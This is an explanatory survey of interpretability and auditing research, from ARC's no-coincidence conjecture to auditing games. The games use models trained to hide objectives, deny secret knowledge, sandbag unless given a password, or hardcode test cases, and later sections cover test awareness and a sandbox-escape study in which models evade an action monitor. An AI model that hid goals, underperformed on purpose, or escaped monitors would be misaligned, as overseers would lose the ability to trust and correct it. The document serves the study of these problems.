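An acceptable explanation need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. About 37 percent of the time, none of them does, and the property holds by luck. The verifier has to accept the circuits for which it holds. An explanation that points out the untouched bits should be enough, even though the verifier will then also accept some circuits that lack the property.

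If the verifier were never allowed to accept a circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable circuit has a short proof that it never outputs 1. The two are connected because any circuit C with n inputs can be turned into a reversible circuit that flips its last n bits unless C outputs 1 on the first n. The reversible circuit has the property exactly when C never outputs 1. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

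ARC first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. But a verifier could recognize nearly all of these without an explanation by running them on a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't work for the reversible version, because even with a typical circuit it would take about 2ⁿ tries to find one output with the forbidden ending.

iO is compatible with the conjecture, which says only that an explanation exists. For an obfuscated circuit, the explanation could contain the original circuit, an explanation of that circuit, and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier would rerun the obfuscator and check that it gets the same result. Someone with only the obfuscated circuit might have no feasible way to find this explanation, which is why ARC wants to record it during training.

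The evidence so far is limited. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason for the property was obvious from looking at the circuit. But small circuits have little room for complicated reasons, so this only weakly supports a conjecture about large ones. Neyman wrote that if the conjecture were false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable and change its research direction.

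### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. Such a network's outputs on different inputs have to be nearly independent, because otherwise a strange pattern may not be a coincidence.

They found that for very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, this depends on the activation function, which must be nonlinear and average zero over inputs from a standard normal distribution. ReLU fails because its average is about 0.399. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the correlation between their signals rises to 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with more layers. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds to different inputs in much the same way. Tanh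 meets both conditions, and so does ReLU with 0.399 subtracted from it.

A neural-network version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input made up of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. As worded, this isn't rare enough. A given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ such inputs, so if the outputs are independent, about 37 percent of random networks have the property by chance. No verifier could accept all of those and still reject 99 percent of random networks. The property would be rare if it required only that no such input make the first half of the outputs all negative.

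Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether their conjecture is true. They argue that if ARC's conjecture is false, this would be evidence that "inscrutable circuits can be common" and that AI models contain them. Networks could then be unreadable even if nobody had obfuscated them.

### Facts that may have no explanation

Matolcsi doubts the no-coincidence principle even in pure mathematics. The main example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of +1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Nearly all mathematicians expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. So ARC had to believe that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for a plan to make AI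 safe.

A trained network also contains facts about the world. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president. Anyone explaining the network's behavior therefore has to take some such facts as given. But if they could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, their explanation would be useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which facts can be taken as given.

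A search for the best explanation of a model can also explain too much. The model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both. The search could then use all its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety.

In a 2026 reply to the post, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC had changed which facts an explanation may accept without accounting for them. An explanation may accept facts about where the data came from, but it must account for everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, ARC now expects an explanation to account for why a chess-playing model is less likely to win after it loses its queen. ARC also prefers simple facts. It takes few parameters to state that "Obama" follows "Barack", while "this model always behaves well"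 is about as complicated as the model itself.

This makes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) claim easier to test but more ambitious. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of working at about zero and recalled that colleagues at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20 percent. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

### How hard it is to find the relevant neurons

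An analyst can have unobfuscated weights and still be unable to find what matters in them. Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit, a small group of neurons responsible for a particular behavior. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard various forms of this search are for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

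In the table, "hard" means that a polynomial-time method for all networks would imply that P equals NP.

| What the analyst looks for | For particular inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of neurons that produces the network's output on its own | Hard | Harder still |
| A small group whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |
| A small group that changes the output when fixed at a chosen value | Hard | Hard |
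| A small group that shares a neuron with every group able to produce the output on its own | Hard | Hard |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any few neurons from a given set | Hard | Hard |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another | Easy | Unknown |
| A group of any size that produces the output, plus one neuron it can't do without | Easy | Unknown |

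A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, far too many to test. There may be better methods than testing every group, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that several common kinds of approximation are also intractable, and that many of the problems remain hard even for networks with few layers.

The last problem in the table is easy because the analyst doesn't need the smallest group. The full network gives the right output. If the empty network doesn't, then when neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must break the output. The neurons left just before that removal form a suitable group. An analyst can find that removal in a million-neuron network with about 20 runs by repeatedly halving the range in which it occurs. The group may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that do nothing for the behavior.

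Checking whether a proposed circuit reproduces a model's behavior on one input takes one run, while checking it on every input can be as hard as circuit satisfiability. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that current search tools often solve the easier problem, which would explain why a circuit can match the model on the inputs a researcher tested and fail on others.

These are worst-case results, so trained networks could be easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say that the experimental evidence so far is against it. But an auditor may not need the smallest possible circuit, since a larger one that reliably predicts when a model will misbehave would be good enough.

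### Changing a network instead of only reading it

Someone who has the weights can also run experiments on the network's internals that someone limited to sending queries can't. They can train the network further (fine-tuning) to see how easily a behavior appears or disappears, or change its internal signals while it runs. In one experiment at Anthropic, engineers amplified a single internal feature associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

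Activation patching uses such changes to find where a network stores information. A researcher runs a language model on "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the next word should be "Mary". The researcher then changes the names so that the answer is different and runs the model again, replacing one internal signal with the corresponding signal from the first run. If the model now favors "Mary", that signal carries information that helps determine the answer, and the researcher has learned this without knowing how the network encodes names.

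iO's guarantee still holds against interventions, because its definition covers every efficient procedure that receives the obfuscated code, including those that edit the code, train it further, and run the result.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tested how a much weaker form of scrambling affects these tools. They randomly renumbered the vocabulary of GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and trained a copy from scratch on about 10 billion tokens of educational text. They then compared it with the standard model on sentences like the one about John and Mary.

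In both models, the same two attention heads in one layer contributed most to the correct answer, and the same heads in later layers worked against it. Patching gave less clear results in the scrambled model. The standard model's answer was mostly fixed by layer 8, while the scrambled model's internal signals were still changing in layers 9 to 11. Florencio and Barton also found that attempts to link internal signals to particular words became too noisy to reconstruct a user's text.

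It isn't clear that the scrambling caused these differences. Before training, the numbers that represent each token are random, so renumbering the tokens should lead to an equivalent model with different labels. OpenAI had also trained the standard model on different text, which could explain the blurrier signals. The matching heads are also puzzling, because the 12 heads in a layer start out interchangeable, so two independently trained models would rely on the same numbered pair only about one time in 66.

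Other lightweight schemes shuffle a model's internal signals directly. Florencio and Barton cite an attack that recovers nearly 100 percent of users' prompts from them, and its running time grows only linearly with the amount of data.

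## Experiments comparing auditors with and without access to weights

The theorems about obfuscation concern the hardest networks to inspect that anyone could build, so they don't show how much the weights of an ordinary language model help an auditor. Researchers study this with auditing games. They train a model to have a hidden property, then ask people or AI agents who don't know the property to find it. The researchers know the right answer and control what each auditor can see.

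Auditors' access varies in more than whether they can inspect the weights. Some can search the training data, train the model further, or compare it with an earlier version. Some auditors limited to queries can still do things a chat website doesn't usually allow, such as writing the first words of the model's answer.

### A hidden objective and the documents that planted it

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned to do whatever it predicted a reward model would score highly. A reward model grades a language model's answers during training, and it can have flaws that the language model learns to exploit.

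*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. In the first stage, the model read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

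Four teams with different access to the weights and the training data then looked for the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. This result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the training data included documents that nearly stated the objective. A team that came across the fictional study could work out the objective without understanding any of the network's neurons.

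A later experiment by Trenton Bricken and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They replaced the human teams with AI agents and gave the agents a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for a given input) into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The agents succeeded when the autoencoder had been trained on the same data as the model, and failed when its training data lacked the fictional study. The audited model was the same each time, so the difference came from the autoencoder's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder worked mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents.

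They then built natural language autoencoders, which didn't need those documents. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first receives the activations at one point in a text and describes them in words. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, and the finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

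The audit used this tool and a new sparse autoencoder, both trained on generic text. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models, not just list the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
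|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the objective | No help |
| First stage only, with the fictional study | No benefit, since searching the data already worked well | No reliable benefit |
| Both stages | Higher success rate | No help |

The first row is the best evidence in these studies that weights can reveal a hidden objective without the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of its activations that labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias. The tool that produced the descriptions started as a copy of a model trained on the fictional study. The tool's own training didn't include the study, so the information must have come from the weights.

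Agents with only the first-stage data also did better than agents with data from both stages, which assumed that the problem came from the second stage and searched mainly there. Extra access can therefore make an audit worse if the auditor starts from a wrong assumption.

The new tool didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. A version trained on a later layer of the network mentioned particular habits but never reward models. The tool's descriptions also include many false statements about the text the model is reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details and give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighboring words.

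### Secrets that the right prompt brings out

In other games, the auditors who did best did not look inside the model. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying they had it. One model gave answers suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers tested methods based on queries and methods based on activations, and judged each by whether it helped an AI auditor guess the secret.

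Prefilling, which needs only queries, did best in every setting. The auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "The user's gender is", and the model continues it. This probably works because training a model to deny something mainly changes how it begins an answer, and prefilling skips the beginning. The secret was thus a property of the function that a few well-chosen queries could reveal, so inspecting the weights could add little.

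Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds of access on a larger scale. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They instilled each behavior by training on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate evasive answers or by doing that and also penalizing confessions. Combining the 14 behaviors with the two methods at each stage produced 56 models.

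The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being audited and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. Each tool was tested in 896 audits, 16 per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or user sampling, with the agent choosing the prompts | Queries | 34.5 to 35.0% |
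| Transcripts from an automated testing program | Queries | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Queries | 58.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a plain text instead of answering a user, and in user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it runs.

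The study included five tools that use the weights: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, a method that lists the words a middle layer already ranks as most likely, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. On models that were trained on documents and to imitate evasive answers, but not penalized for confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. On models that were also penalized for confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly canceled out.

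The best query tools clearly beat the best tools that use the weights, but much of their lead came from a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers. Most of the weight-based tools ran on a fixed set of 50 general prompts instead. When the agent had to choose its own prompts, the same query tools did no better than ordinary chat.

A fixed set of prompts seriously limits an auditor who studies activations, because activations exist only for inputs that someone runs. For example, none of the weight-based tools helped to expose the model that praised Anthropic researchers, perhaps because nothing in the general prompts triggered the behavior. User sampling with the helper exposed it in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another, because the model, when asked to write a user's message, produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor who studies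 activations therefore still has to find the right input, as a tester does. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to avoid this problem, but they don't yet work on trained language models.

Text completion helped mainly with the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 83 to 87 percent of audits of those models, which means its average on the others was only about 31 percent. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behavior will probably reproduce parts of them when it continues plain text. In these audits, the auditor seems to be recovering the training data through queries, much as the earlier sparse autoencoder did through activations.

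Anyone who has the weights can also use every query tool in the table, since they control all the text the model receives. A customer of a chat website usually can't use prefilling or text completion. So an auditor who relies on queries still has to negotiate for more access than the public gets.

### Evidence that an agent fails to use

A tool can have a low success rate even when it reveals useful evidence, because the agents using it may fail to act on that evidence. One of the 56 models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a direct clue to the behavior. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify it.

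Agents also neglected good tools. Two thirds of the agents that could use text completion without a helper never tried it. Others followed false leads, particularly with honesty steering, which often made models admit to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool shows and what an agent achieves with it.

On a behavior that agents rarely found by chatting, almost any good tool could help. One group of models expressed skepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. For the version trained on documents with the milder training against confession, the number of successful audits out of 16 was:

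- 1 with ordinary chat
- 8 with the sparse autoencoder
- 14 with the language model that answers questions about activations
- 15 with prefilling or text completion, using the helper

The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behavior, and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An auditor deciding whether a company may release a model would also need to know how often the method reports hidden behavior in a model that has none.

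### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), included both models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed their abilities during a test, and models that did not. A sandbagging model could appear too weak to be dangerous, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards.

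A red team prepared five models for the main game. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they did worse on some tests unless the input contained a password. The password had to raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. The other three models performed normally but had distracting quirks, such as using many double negatives. To win, a blue team had to be at least 90 percent confident that each sandbagger was one, be at most 50 percent confident that any other model was, and support its accusations with understandable evidence.

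| Phase | Methods the blue team could use | Time | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading transcripts, prompting, probes on activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Training the models on up to 16 correct answers, and other training | 80 person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging, mainly because it relied on transcripts in which harmless behavior looked suspicious. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average.

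Queries failed because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker, including the probability it assigned to each possible token. If the imitation were perfect, no query without the password could distinguish such a model from a genuinely weak one. The auditor would be like someone guessing a 40-bit password and seeing normal-looking output after every failed attempt.

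The probes, simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception, did better. They correctly flagged deception in one sandbagger on many different tests. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team had no good way to check which detections were correct.

Training was the most effective method. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored every sandbagger's full performance. One example can be enough to stop a model from hiding a skill, though it is unlikely to teach the model a skill it lacks. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging before a test, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging.

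This required the blue team to change the weights but not to read them. A developer could let outside auditors do the same through a service that trains the model on their examples and lets them query the result.

With only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, the sample is too small to give reliable rates. The red team also built the sandbagging into the models directly. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might reveal them in its written reasoning, or might resist retraining better than a model with a password does.

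### Whether an audit needs more than queries

Researchers were already debating how much access auditors should have before most of these games took place. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require more than querying a model and observing its outputs. It also covers adversarial attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. Later results support its position most clearly on fine-tuning, since one training example did what 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes could not. The evidence on interpretability is mixed. Examining activations revealed the objective behind the reward-model habits, but varied prompts worked better on the 56 models with planted behaviors.

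*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work whatever its internal design, and carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. This argument is compatible with queries alone being insufficient. But the paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Sandbagging is a direct counterexample, because a model that can recognize a test may behave differently once it is in use.

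Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6 by describing its activations at 50 random points in each response. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5 percent of the responses showed signs that the model had identified the situation as a test. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested, so someone reading only its outputs would have seen no sign of this. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

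Nobody can check these readings against what the model represented about its situation. They did move in the expected direction when the researchers steered the activations, and stayed level or fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. But on a test involving blackmail, the readings detected less awareness than the model expressed in its text, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long.

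### Behavior that nobody planted

In all the games described so far, researchers planted the properties in the models. This lets them score the auditors, but it may also make the weights unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a finished model on one narrow subject changes a small, interpretable part of its activations. A tendency that develops gradually over months of ordinary training could be spread much more widely, and there might be no earlier version of the model without it for comparison.

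One unplanned behavior appeared in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model, based on slight cues, represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote a Russian word. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

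In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Its activations indicated that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. No other team tried to solve either case using only queries, so these successes don't show how much access to the weights helped.

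A failure to find anything is harder to interpret. The auditor may have chosen the wrong layer, used a tool that lacked the relevant concept, or never run the input that triggers the behavior. Each of these happened in one of the games. Cryptographic techniques could also alter a network in ways that no efficient algorithm could detect from the weights, although none of the games used such a construction.

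Finding nothing in an audit is more reassuring if the method usually detects hidden behavior when it exists. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has one of these planted behaviors, and uses a method that never flags a model without one. On the hardest of the four groups of models, the tools succeeded in an average of 22 percent of audits. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the auditor's estimate only to 44 percent. At the 87 percent rate that text completion achieved on the easiest group, it would lower the estimate to 12 percent. Nobody knows which rate is closer for a new model from a leading company, because nobody knows what kind of training produced its hidden behaviors, if it has any.

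### Interpretability in late 2026

For several years, auditors could read an unusually informative kind of output, the reasoning that language models often write out before they answer. A monitor can check this text for signs of bad intentions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that make such checks possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

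*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. According to the article, AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about one run in six ended in an undetected escape.

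If more of a model's reasoning takes place only in its activations, an auditor who sees only text has less evidence. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its aims. The team used to work mainly towards a full account of how networks compute, by breaking them into understandable parts. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehavior that a model's text doesn't reveal and finding its cause. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations.

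Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neither team concluded that networks are unreadable in principle, and in October 2026 one prominent researcher argued that networks are much more readable than most people in the field had thought.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the usual explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, which is that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into each one almost arbitrarily. If so, an analyst needs a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary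 of an MIT Technology Review article.

Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 percent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7 percent of the neurons it examined as interpretable. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on how much weak activations matter and on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron that responds to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

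*Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, since researchers could know what each neuron responds to and still understand very little of what millions of them do together.

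inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured one aspect of this. The study tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep active for a given token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many of them. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an analyst would have far more of them to combine when explaining a single word.

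Single neurons can be useful even without such an explanation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to help an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors. This requires the weights of both versions, which a developer has but an outside auditor may not.

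They also examined models after "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. They found evidence in the neurons that most of the unlearning methods they tested had hidden this knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only tested the model might conclude that the knowledge was gone, because the model does badly on questions about the subject.
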